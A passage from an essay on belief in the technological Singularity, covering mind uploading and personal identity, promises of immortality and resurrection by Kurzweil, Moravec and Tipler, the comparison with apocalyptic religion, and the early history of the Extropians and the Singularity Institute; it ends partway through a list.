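Vinge expected the loop within a few thousand years. His worry is better understood as a psychological one, that the same mind would keep having the same kinds of thoughts. A computer with a fixed memory and no outside input must eventually repeat itself exactly, because it has a limited number of possible states. But for a memory of 10¹⁵ bytes, that number has more than two thousand trillion digits, so exact repetition is not mathematically necessary within a few thousand years.

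Forgetting might keep life fresh, but a mind with room for only 200 years of memories would, at the age of 5,000, remember nothing of its first 4,800 years. A mind that grew would preserve more. Vinge says that the later being would be everything the original was, only "so much vastly more". But he also expects minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, which makes it unclear which original mind the later being would continue.

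In Moravec's article "After Life", uploaded people first alter their capacity for boredom, then add memory and exchange skills with others. Although his argument is about preserving the individual, he writes that in the long run they will remember mostly other people's experiences. He had already concluded in 1986 that an immortal "cannot hope to survive unchanged".

Old people differ greatly from the children they were, but people don't usually think the children died. Someone who is satisfied with that kind of continuity may be satisfied with 5,000 years of it, but anyone who wants their present character and attachments to last forever probably cannot have that, whether or not they are uploaded.

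### Deciding whether to upload

Philosophers are too divided to settle whether an uploaded copy would be the same person. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive teletransportation and 31 per cent towards the view that they would die. Fewer would probably expect people to survive uploading, because the copy would also have to be conscious without living tissue. Chalmers leans towards optimism about survival but would hesitate to undergo uploading that destroyed his brain.

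Slow replacement is safer than scanning, since most people who think you could survive a scan would also think you could survive slow replacement. But it needs instruments that can read and replace neurons in a living brain, while the method closest to existing technology slices and scans a dead one. The easiest procedure to develop is therefore the most likely to produce only a copy.

If you had 40 years left and an upload would run for 1,000, uploading would give you more expected years whenever the chance that the upload was conscious and was you exceeded 4 per cent. If it would run forever, any chance above zero would be enough, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation. The calculation also leaves out a healthy person's option to live the 40 years first and upload at the end, when there would be much less to lose.

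Waiting to hear from earlier customers would not help much. They could reveal that the procedure had damaged their memories, but a perfect copy would say it had survived whether or not that was true. Some people might want a copy anyway, to look after their children or finish their work, as the replica on Mars promises to do.

The question already matters in practice for people who arrange to have their brains preserved because, as Chalmers points out, their views on identity could affect the instructions they leave. Someone who thinks a person is a pattern can ask to be scanned as soon as scanning is good enough, while someone who thinks a person is a particular brain should ask to wait until doctors can revive it.

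## The promised life: virtual worlds, immortal machines and a waking universe

People who have their brains preserved hope to wake up in a future that a few authors have described in detail. The promises range from extra decades of health to a universe in which ordinary matter has become a computer, and some include the return of people who died centuries ago.

### Three ways of not dying

Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, retells a European AI researcher's story about a dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. They could "simply upload our consciousnesses instead". Nobody has yet uploaded even a worm. The host also treated living on and leaving descendants as much the same thing. Writers on the Singularity often do this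 too, although they are promising at least three different things:

| Kind of immortality | What could still end it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Longer biological life: medicine keeps the same body going | Accidents, violence, new diseases or a slowdown in medical progress | No known law of physics forbids it, but nobody can stop ageing |
| Survival as software: a program continues the person's mind | Loss of every copy, or of the machines to run them | Physics allows fast enough computers, but the program might not be conscious or be the same person |
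| Survival through heirs: machines carry on civilisation | Whatever ends civilisation | It needs the least new science, but everyone now alive still dies |

"Longevity escape velocity" is the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. In 2001 Kurzweil expected it within ten years. According to The New Republic's review of his 2024 book, he now expects people to begin reaching it this decade. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy rose by about three months a year for most of the period since 1840, but it has risen more slowly recently. Progress would have to become at least four times as fast and then never slow down. Even without ageing, someone with a one in 1,000 chance of dying each year, roughly a young adult's risk, would have an even chance of dying within about 700 years.

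Moravec is the best-known advocate of machine heirs, which he calls "mind children". In his 1988 book, he looked forward to a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he wanted to be there himself. In his article "After Life", he admitted that being upstaged by robots would be disappointing. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk, so he proposed uploading to let people join in.

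### Life in a chosen body

Kurzweil expects people to spend most of their time in virtual reality, where they could have a different body for every occasion. He writes that nearly all the magic in the Harry Potter novels will become possible. People will play quidditch and turn into other creatures, either in virtual worlds or, with the help of tiny machines, in the physical one. In his 2024 book, he predicts that during the 2030s people will also connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud. The artificial part of the mind will then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by 2045.

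He dismisses the worry that people who live much longer will use up the Earth's resources. In 2005 he wrote that in the 2020s, nanotechnology-based manufacturing devices would be able to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. Three years of that decade remain, and no such device exists.

Moravec imagines that uploaded people could change how fast they think. At a thousand times normal speed, an object dropped from one metre would seem to take seven and a half minutes to land, long enough to look up the best way to catch it. They could also travel between planets as laser signals and wake up in bodies waiting for them there. Both ideas are consistent with known physics if uploading works, because faster computers run programs faster and lasers already carry data. But his idea of visiting a neutron star in a body made of "neutron stuff" is only a fantasy, since nobody knows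 how to build anything out of such matter.

Moravec (1992) points out in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that distant places would seem further away to faster minds, because signals would still travel no faster than light. To someone thinking a thousand times faster, a message to the other side of the Earth and back would seem to take at least two minutes, and a conversation with an ordinary person would be unbearably slow.

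Moravec also thought that human minds would need simulated bodies. He wrote that people floating in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours because the brain keeps searching for signals. He allowed 10¹⁵ bits for a mind and a thousand times as many for its body and surroundings.

### Bringing back the dead

Some of the promises extend to people who died before anyone could scan them. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagines superintelligent archaeologists who reconstruct the dead "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life". The archaeologists would work from genes, films, handwriting, medical records and friends' memories, and would use instruments that could measure buried objects atom by atom.

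Kurzweil hopes that an AI will re-create his father, Fredric, a conductor who died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. The AI would use the boxes of Fredric's papers that Kurzweil has kept. A chatbot already answers questions with sentences from Fredric's writings.

A writer for the magazine The New Atlantis quotes Moravec's passage and objects that records mostly show a person from the outside. A cinema ticket doesn't reveal what somebody thought of the film, and letters contain what their author wanted others to read. Even a hundred thousand typed pages hold only about two billion bits, which is two millionths of what Moravec allowed for a mind.

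Many different inner lives could lie behind the same letters, so an AI that filled the gaps in the records with likely guesses would be inventing the private part of the person. A believer can answer that the records don't have to supply everything, because people's brains have a great deal in common. This would help the AI produce a convincing likeness, and Kurzweil could judge whether it matched his memories of his father, but he could not check anything his father never told him.

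Moravec made the more radical suggestion, quoted in the kottke.org post *Are We Living in a Simulation?*, that powerful enough AIs could work out the past by "tracing atomic events backward in time". The essay *Resurrection through simulation* considers the objection that the AIs would need to know the state of every atom on Earth and of every particle of light that has left it. Light that left the Earth when Isaac Newton died is now almost 300 light years away, and nothing can catch up with it, so the AIs couldn't collect all of this information. The essay concedes that reversing all of history would take a ridiculous amount of computing. It proposes that the AI instead start from the surviving facts and simulate the likely histories that fit them, which again produces a guess.

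*You Only Live Twice*, another essay on simulating the dead, advises people to preserve as many traces of their personality as possible. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to leave a good likeness, and following it takes little effort.

### The sixth epoch

Kurzweil places all of this in a history of the universe with six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the one before:

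1. Physics and chemistry: atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. Biology: DNA stores the instructions for living things.
3. Brains: animals process and store information in their nervous systems.
4. Technology: people build devices that do the same.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence, in which the Singularity begins.
6. The universe wakes up: intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy so that they compute as well as possible.

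In 2024 Ray Kurzweil wrote that humanity was still in the fourth of his six epochs and that the fifth would begin when a machine passed the Turing test. In the sixth, ordinary matter becomes what he calls "computronium", matter that computes as densely as physics allows. The list presents history and prediction as a single sequence, but the four epochs that have already begun do not show that the other two will follow.

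Moravec estimated how many people such matter could hold. He put the number of atoms in the solar system at 10⁵⁶, which would store 10⁵⁴ bits at one bit per hundred atoms. A city of a million people, with their simulated bodies and surroundings, would need 10²⁴ bits, so there would be room for 10³⁰ cities. Nearly all those atoms are in the Sun, which the builders would have to take apart to use them. The planets alone would have room for about 10²⁸ cities. These figures cover only storage, and running the cities would also take energy.

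Nothing in physics forbids turning a planet into computers, although nobody knows how to do it. The claim about the whole universe is much weaker. Kurzweil admits that getting round the speed of light is "highly speculative", so his civilisation would probably need at least four years to reach the nearest star and 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a signal sent today at the speed of light would never reach roughly 95 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can see, and neither would machines sent to wake them up.

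### Resurrection at the end of time

The physicist Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, promised more than Kurzweil or Moravec: eternal life for everybody who has ever lived. He said he had begun his career as a convinced atheist, and that his own branch of physics had forced him to this conclusion. Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, gives a clear summary of the physics, which Tipler worked out partly with the cosmologist John Barrow. With Tipler's promise of resurrection added, the story runs as follows:

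1. The universe stops expanding and collapses towards a single point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point.
2. By then intelligent life has spread everywhere. It steers the collapse and draws energy from the fact that space shrinks faster in some directions than in others.
3. As the universe heats up, thought speeds up. Life does more computing in each remaining half of the time than in the half before, so infinitely many thoughts fit into a finite time.
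4. With unlimited computing power, the minds of the far future emulate the dead, who live on in virtual worlds.

Our species would not survive to see this, because the temperature rises towards infinity. Tipler accepted that humans must die out, and thought it mattered only that thinking, feeling beings would continue. The final minds would need total knowledge to survive, including knowledge of every past life, so he expected them to bring people back. The collapse would also solve the problem of the escaped light, since light from the whole of history would eventually converge on these minds.

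Tipler had another method in case the records were lost. The Bekenstein bound limits the information in any region to about 3 × 10⁴³ bits times its mass in kilograms times its radius in metres. A human being weighs less than 100 kilograms and fits inside a sphere with a radius of one metre, which gives at most 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits. A human being could therefore be in no more than about 10^(10⁴⁵) states, and an unlimited computer could run them all.

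The bound is sound physics, but the method would re-create you along with everyone you might have been, including people who remember marriages and crimes that never happened, and nothing would distinguish the real you from the rest. In the same 1998 essay, Moravec says that a library of every possible book holds no information, because finding a particular book in it takes as much effort as writing it. The same argument applies to a computer that runs every possible person, though Moravec doesn't use it against Tipler.

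According to Birtel, reactions to the book ranged "from outrage to incredulity". Evidence against the book came in 1998, when two teams of astronomers measuring exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe was accelerating. If the acceleration continues, the universe will never collapse. In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, Horgan (2024) asked Tipler what had changed since he wrote the book. Tipler said he had expected an acceleration but had wrongly placed it in the contracting phase, and called this "the worst mistake of my life!" He now thinks life in the far future will be able to control the acceleration.

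He also claims to have proved that the universe must collapse. He argues that a black hole that evaporated completely would destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids, so the universe must end before that happens to any black hole. But if the information escapes with the Hawking radiation, as many physicists think, a black hole can evaporate completely without destroying it, and the proof fails. Recent galaxy surveys provide tentative evidence that the acceleration of the universe's expansion is weakening, but weaker acceleration doesn't mean the universe will collapse.

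### Who runs the servers

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) explores what it might mean for uploaded people to depend on machines that somebody has to own. It is set in the middle of the twenty-first century, when people can have themselves scanned and run as programs called Copies. Even the richest Copies live 17 times more slowly than people outside. Poorer ones buy processor time wherever it is cheap and run far more slowly still. When a project to control the weather starts buying up the world's computing power, the Copies have reason to worry, because they are bidding for the same machines.

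The prices are plausible. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 10¹⁸ operations per second for a model of every neuron and connection, which would require about $5.5 million worth of AI chips at late-2025 prices. A recent chip does roughly 4 trillion operations per joule, so an upload would draw about 250 kilowatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain, and use some $200,000 worth of electricity a year. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the recent rate, the chips would cost about $5,500 after 17 years. An ordinary person might one day be able to afford to run as software, but would have to keep paying for as long as they wanted to live.

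Moravec took this problem more seriously than most believers. In his 1992 essay, uploads and AIs share an economy in which everyone has to earn memory and computing time. Those who don't earn enough "shrink and disappear", or merge with others. He expected humans to do badly, and compared them in their simulated bodies to deep-sea divers lumbering among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, they would first give up the simulated body and then replace their own ways of thinking with programs bought from the AIs. The resulting mind could "in no sense be considered any longer human". An upload might therefore go bankrupt, or might stay solvent by gradually turning into something else, which undermines the promise of immortality that Moravec himself wanted to come true.

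Backups protect an uploaded mind against accidents better than against the failure or decisions of the company that stores them. Suppose there are ten copies of you, each with a 1 per cent chance of destruction this year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten is one in a hundred billion billion. But if one company stores all ten, its bankruptcy or a court order could erase them together. Whether erasing just one would be killing depends on whether each copy counts as a separate person.

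Copying somebody by force could be worse than deletion. *Permutation City* opens with a Copy of a man called Paul Durham, who wakes up and tries to use the command that lets Copies end their own lives. The original Durham has disabled it because he wants a Copy to experiment on. A thief who stole a backup could do the same to anyone. If the copy ran at a thousand times normal speed, eight hours in a locked machine would feel like eleven months, and the victim's family might never know the copy existed.

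The New Republic complains that Kurzweil shows little suspicion of the companies and governments that would own such systems. Kurzweil expects new technology to become cheap and spread to everyone, as the smartphone did. Billions of people do own smartphones, but a few companies control much of the software and many of the data centres that the phones rely on. People whose minds ran partly in the cloud would depend on such companies for their own thoughts. Uploads could reduce the danger by owning their hardware, as the richest Copies do, and by keeping backups in several countries. They would also need laws that treated them as people and not as their host's property, and somebody outside the machine to enforce those laws.

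In his 1998 essay, Moravec offers a way out of this problem. He argues that every possible world is equally real to the minds inside it, whether or not anyone runs it on a computer, and that a computer only lets outsiders look in. He concludes that people who create a sealed simulation full of suffering are not necessarily more wicked than novelists who write about unhappy characters, because the suffering already existed. He says the same of a secure physical enclosure, so his argument would also excuse someone who tortured a prisoner in a cellar and was never found out, which is a good reason to reject it.

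Egan's Durham comes to believe something similar. He sells rich Copies places in a simulated universe, promising that it will continue without any computer after he runs it briefly and switches it off. In the novel he turns out to be right. In reality, no experiment supports the idea, and if it were true, nobody would need to upload.

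## Whether the belief is a religion

Religions promised eternal life and the return of the dead long before Moravec and Kurzweil did, so critics often call belief in the Singularity a religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most careful case for the comparison. He starts from apocalypses, texts that report a revelation from God, usually about the end of the present world. Two examples are the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra, a Jewish text written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem.

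Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, says that early apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world they lived in, longed for a heavenly one, and expected people to receive purified bodies so that they could live there. He finds all three traits in popular books on robotics and AI, above all Moravec's and Kurzweil's. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, notes that the ancient writers also thought God had settled the outcome in advance.

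### How close the likeness is

In the ancient texts, evil powers make good people suffer. Geraci thinks Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into mind and body instead. The body learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies, and Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. But Kurzweil's writing does not show contempt for the body. In his *Epilogue*, he says that people turn out to be "central, after all", partly because of their "modest-looking thumbs". The transhumanist Giulio Prisco accepts the word "religion" but objects to this part of Geraci's account. In *Book Review* (2010), he calls bodies and brains good machines and thinks engineers can build better ones. This view of the body is much milder than the hostility toward Rome in 4 Ezra.

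A heavenly world is easier to find in writing about the Singularity. Kurzweil writes that "dumb" matter will become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, draw a more specific parallel between Revelation and Moravec's future, which both have two stages. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God replaces the Earth and creates the New Jerusalem. Moravec's future begins with a comfortable life on Earth while machines do the work, followed by a much stranger existence in cyberspace.

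However, Kurzweil's new world obeys the laws of physics. He puts the limit for the whole universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, though he speculates about spreading to other universes. Krüger notes that Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, while writers on the Singularity say that nobody can see what comes afterwards. Revelation even specifies that the city is a cube about 2,200 kilometres along each side.

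On purified bodies, Paul told the Christians of Corinth that the dead would rise imperishable, and Kurzweil says that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". But Paul expected each person to have one glorified body, while in Kurzweil's account people could change bodies as often as they change clothes. Kevin Warwick, an engineer whom Geraci groups with Kurzweil, expects people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

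Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) argues that even the wish to keep the same mind follows a Near Eastern pattern, because in Hinduism and Buddhism personality does not carry over from one life to the next. Moravec's view fits this argument poorly, since he expects uploaded people to eventually remember mostly other people's experiences.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns takes the place of God's plan. Bess complains in *Appendix L* that Kurzweil treats history as an acorn growing into an oak, a view nobody could confirm or refute without standing outside history. Bess is right about this overall view of history, but people can check Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Not all believers think the outcome is settled, either. Vinge, for example, described several futures without a Singularity.

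Geraci's three original features are also so general that any plan to remove a great evil will look a little like an apocalypse. The campaign against smallpox, for example, began in a world full of suffering, promised a world without the disease, and changed people's bodies with a vaccine so that they could live in it. The likeness is stronger evidence of religious influence when it involves something such a plan doesn't need, like Moravec's two stages or the belief that the change is close, certain and total.

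### What Geraci learned from believers and engineers

Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked. Many of the older staff had read *Mind Children*, and quite a few students knew its ideas from science fiction. But many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Moravec had left to build warehouse robots. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci recalls that Moravec declined by email to discuss the future, saying he was busy building it.

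Geraci surveyed robot enthusiasts and found that 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind. He publicised the survey through robotics websites, so the respondents were probably keener readers than most.

He found more open believers in Second Life, a virtual world where transhumanists held seminars about religion. Prisco, who belonged to this circle, recalls that when he joined the Extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s, he thought he had found "a powerful new religion for the new millennium". He kept this from the list because he expected its members to throw him out.

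The fieldwork suggests that the same forecast can be a faith for one person and a half-remembered science-fiction plot for another. Whether the faith counts as a religion depends on the definition. Geraci uses one from the historian David Chidester, who calls religion "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits that definition, but so would much science fiction and perhaps a debate about animal rights. A definition that required gods or worship would exclude most believers in the Singularity. Two more useful questions are whether their ideas came from religion and whether evidence can change their minds.

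### Ancestors and lookalikes

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that modern hopes for technology descend directly from Christian ones. In his account, some medieval Christians came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost. This hope then passed through Francis Bacon and the early Royal Society to the builders of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. Noble's case is strongest for people like Bacon, who stated a religious purpose, and weaker for modern engineers, who may have inherited the language without the belief.

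Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, suggests a looser relationship. He thinks people in many cultures have wanted to transform their bodies and societies. Before the Enlightenment they could express these wishes only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practices, and the Enlightenment turned them into projects. If he is right, transhumanism grew out of the same wishes as religion rather than out of religion itself.

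The Enlightenment is a plausible source for Kurzweil's view of history. In 1795 the French philosopher Condorcet, a critic of the Church, published a history of human progress divided into ten epochs, the last of them in the future. He expected lives to keep getting longer, with no limit that anyone could name. But according to Krüger, the scholar of religion Ernst Benz argued that the idea of history speeding up is older and Christian. Columbus, for example, thought that the end of the world was approaching and that he was helping to convert Satan's last empire.

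Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, is another forerunner who resembles the Singularity's believers without having clearly influenced them. An Orthodox Christian, he thought humanity's "common task" was to use science to raise all its ancestors from the dead, and to settle other planets to make room for them. Kurzweil's hope of re-creating his father is strikingly similar, but the main English selection of Fedorov's writings appeared only in 1990, and Moravec had already written about rebuilding people in 1978. Fedorov also believed that the living owed the dead a resurrection, whereas Moravec, in a passage that Prisco quotes, said only that a machine society could reconstitute human beings "if an appropriate circumstance ever arose".

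J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and communist, may have influenced Moravec indirectly. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), Bernal imagined people moving their brains into machines, linking them together, and perhaps eventually turning into light. He took his title from the three traditional enemies of the Christian soul, but he proposed to defeat them with science. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke admired the essay, and Geraci says that Clarke influenced Moravec. But Moravec could also have found similar ideas elsewhere, because science fiction was full of them by then.

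The evidence is much better for Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. He thought evolution was drawing all minds together towards an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. Tipler borrowed the name for his own end of the universe and, with Barrow, discussed the similarities. Krüger argues that Kurzweil then adopted Tipler's idea of intelligence filling the universe. Another link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a friend of Teilhard's who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. Huxley wrote the introduction to the English translation of Teilhard's main book, but said there that he could not follow Teilhard on the supernatural.

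Some parallels are too slight to show any influence. Kurzweil says the Singularity is like the sun, hard to look at directly. Krüger cites the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, who compares this image with one from Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century theologian who found the light in which God dwells too bright for his soul's eye. But everyone knows the sun is hard to look at, so Kurzweil could have thought of the image independently.

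Geraci's comparison with Japan is a better test. If a Christian background shapes Western hopes for machines, people with another background should hope for something different. He reports that Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the Buddha-nature, and his colleague Minoru Asada says that Japanese people see a machine as "a friend or partner". None of them treats the robot as a way to escape the body. This supports Geraci's argument, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion.

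### The Rapture of the Nerds

The best-known version of the comparison is a joke, "the Rapture of the Nerds," about people who hope to upload themselves. It refers to the Rapture, when many evangelical Protestants expect Christ to take living believers up to meet him and leave everyone else behind.

Writers usually credit the joke to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. It appears in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), though SF Encyclopedia and Shalizi's *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* both quote the words as "the Rapture for nerds". MacLeod may not have invented it. In a 2012 online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, Stross said MacLeod had told him the phrase came from somewhere else, but Stross could not remember where.

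The Extropians made much the same joke about themselves. Anders Sandberg's website quotes an entry from "Godling's Glossary" that defines the Singularity as "The Techno-Rapture" and then as a black hole in the Extropian worldview. The glossary's author used the name David Victor de Transend. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, lists "dV/dt" as the signature of a member called David Krieger, so Krieger probably wrote the glossary. Krüger dates the entry to 1998, the year of MacLeod's novel, so it is unclear who made the joke first.

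People who use the phrase to dismiss the Singularity tend to forget that in the novel, MacLeod's narrator is mocking people who really did upload themselves and became powerful enough to be dangerous. Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, told his fellow Extropians that "people like us are clearly the bad guys". Stross, who had just published a novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds* with Cory Doctorow, described himself as "a skeptic, not a hater" who would find it rather cool if everyone went off to "AI heaven".

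### What believers say in reply

In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky called "apocalyptism" the "dreaded fourth meaning" of the word Singularity. He imagined somebody hearing third-hand that nerds expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing" and deciding it must be a geek religion. He complained that this label only describes the people and leaves out the argument. Each of his three schools of Singularity thought has premises and a conclusion that someone can attack.

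That is fair, but supporters of the Singularity had given critics some material. Krüger quotes the young Yudkowsky saying that he was working to "save everyone, heal the planet, solve all the problems of the world". In December 1996, in a thread called "Singularity-worship" on the Extropians' mailing list, someone, probably Sandberg, warned that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky answered that reviving frozen people was a job for superhuman minds, and that his own was to concentrate on short-term, practical things. He found it incredible that anyone could read about the Singularity and then sit back and wait for it. Eight months later, he conceded the point in a message to the list titled *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (Yudkowsky, 1997), which described a professor who had read his essay on the Singularity, liked it and said, "Perhaps I'll retire".

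Other believers reject the comparison to religion because they hope for nothing supernatural. Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, calls the Singularity the opposite of religion because it depends on confidence in human abilities. This answers anyone who thinks believers are waiting for a miracle, but people can also be overconfident in human abilities, and that confidence needs evidence too.

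In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil grants that his expectations resemble religious ones, but says he reached them by studying trends so that he could time his inventions. For him, being a Singularitarian (someone who believes in the Singularity and has thought about what it implies) is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". Yet in a conversation in the same chapter, he and Bill Gates agree that the world needs a new religion. When Gates asks whether it has a God, Kurzweil answers, "Not yet, but there will be."

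He explains this under the heading "The Singularity as Transcendence". He argues that evolution produces more and more knowledge, intelligence, beauty and love, all of which monotheists say God has without limit. He concludes that evolution moves towards God without ever arriving, and that freeing minds from biology is a spiritual undertaking.

Kurzweil therefore accepts that his conclusions are religious and denies only that he reached them by faith. This position is consistent, but it means that his evidence alone has to support the conclusions. His curves are evidence about computing, and none of them measures love.

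### Can a religious idea be right?

The origin of a belief does not show that it is false. The astronomer Johannes Kepler was sure that God had designed the solar system geometrically. This conviction led him to mistakenly fit the planets' orbits around a nested set of solid shapes, but it also helped keep him working on the orbit of Mars until he found that it was an ellipse.

Why people hold a belief affects how much weight to give their opinions. If fear of death would make many clever people believe in the Singularity whatever the evidence, the number of clever believers is poor evidence for it. The same goes for people who reject the idea to avoid looking foolish. The novelist Rudy Rucker, in Gizmodo's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, calls the nerd-rapture joke "a defensive move".

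Geraci has a better reason for doubt, which is that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But he also says that a forecast based on measured progress is at least more promising than one based on a dream. How much the record counts against the Singularity depends on whether you compare it with apocalyptic visions or with forecasts about computers, some of which have come true.

One important difference is that Kurzweil and Moravec explain how the change is supposed to happen. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, an apocalyptic group in Bedford, England, whose members believed they lived on the site of the Garden of Eden. The society sent sick people free squares of linen that carried its founder's divine breath. Recipients were to dip a square in tap water, drink the water and report the results. The society offered no explanation of how the breath worked that anyone could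 examine separately. Uploading depends on several things that can fail individually. Chips could stop getting cheaper, for example, or a program made from a perfect scan of an animal could fail to behave as the animal did.

Setting dates that can fail separates belief in the Singularity from religion less clearly, because religious groups set them too. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, many gave up, but others decided that the event had taken place in heaven, and some of these went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church. How people respond when a date passes matters more. Kurzweil deserves credit for reviewing his old forecasts in public, though he grades them generously.

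The Singularity also lacks a last judgement. Krüger points out that in Jewish and Christian tradition, God saves people according to their conduct, whereas believers in the Singularity offer immortality to everyone alive. He finds universal salvation stated explicitly only among the Unitarian Universalists, and Kurzweil grew up a Unitarian. But Krüger warns against making much of this, because other advocates of the Singularity reached the same conclusion. (Fedorov also wanted everybody back.)

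The conditions for immortality are practical rather than moral. The living have to survive long enough, and the dead need to have left good records. In an essay on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, Doctorow jokes that the "pure and kosher" will live to see the great day. Kurzweil has reportedly taken 150 vitamin pills a day to stay alive.

### Why the date so often falls within a lifetime

The religious comparison is most useful for explaining why the idea attracts people. In *God in the Machine*, O'Gieblyn (2017) describes discovering Kurzweil after losing her evangelical faith. He again offered her a resurrection and a remade Earth, this time on the authority of science. The promise is also more urgent than most forecasts, because someone who dies a year before medicine defeats ageing would miss out on immortality.

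This could bias the dates. In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes gave a talk about her colleagues' predictions of immortality. Krüger reports that she found almost all of them expected it within their own lifetimes, when they were about 70. Kurzweil roughly fits the pattern. At 53, he expected longevity escape velocity within a decade, and at 76 he expected people to begin reaching it by about 2030.

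But Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky became more cautious as they aged, and their later estimates put superhuman AI no earlier than 2050, when Moravec would be over 100. Armstrong and his colleague Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI. They found that both experts and non-experts favoured dates 15 to 20 years away, but they found no general tendency for people to place AI just within their own lifetimes. Their study covered AI, not immortality, so Maes could still be right about the people she knew.

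This kind of bias is a reason to distrust a believer's predicted date for the Singularity, but it does not make the event impossible. The comparison with religion is not evidence about whether a scan could capture a memory or a program could be conscious, because people's religious reasons for wanting a technology do not affect whether it would work.

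## How the belief spread and what it is used for

Belief in the Singularity spread through a mailing list, then a few small institutes, and finally some of the richest companies in the world. The meaning of the word changed along the way, and most of the company leaders who use it in 2026 are no longer talking about living forever.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal output had doubled. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The idea alone did not start a movement, and most histories of the Singularity leave Adams out.

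### From believers to activists

The Extropians were better organised. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, naming it after an imagined opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. They wanted longer lives and greater intelligence, and mostly trusted free markets to provide them. Their mailing list began in 1991, and Hanson, Finney, Sandberg, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all argued there at some point. Few academics joined. Fisher and Severini think universities share the blame for the movement's odd vocabulary and loose methods, because the scholars best able to criticise its long-range forecasts dismissed them instead.

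In 1991 Mark Potts, an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky narrowed the term to people who thought the event would be natural and not mystical, expected it to benefit the world, and worked to bring it about.

That year Yudkowsky, who was 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, to make the Singularity happen sooner. He still assumed, as he had in the debate of 1998, that a superintelligence would work out what was good and then do it. Within about eight months he began to doubt this. He thought a machine might be extremely good at achieving its goals without having good goals, so somebody had to find out how to give it the right ones. He called this problem "friendly AI". It became the institute's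 main work, and the institute spent most of its existence warning people about the Singularity.

The institute also ran the Singularity Summits, yearly conferences held from 2006 to 2012, where Kurzweil spoke alongside people who feared what he was forecasting. The investor Peter Thiel was a major donor. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, spoke at that year's Summit and used the occasion to approach Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

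Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It granted no degrees but taught entrepreneurs and executives about fast-improving technologies, with the stated aim of preparing future leaders for accelerating change. People at Singularity University looked forward to the Singularity, while those at the Singularity Institute feared it. In late 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit and its own name to the university, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute soon afterwards.

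The Russian media entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov took the promise of immortality most literally. He founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 with a four-stage plan:

1. By 2020, a robot body that a person controls by thought.
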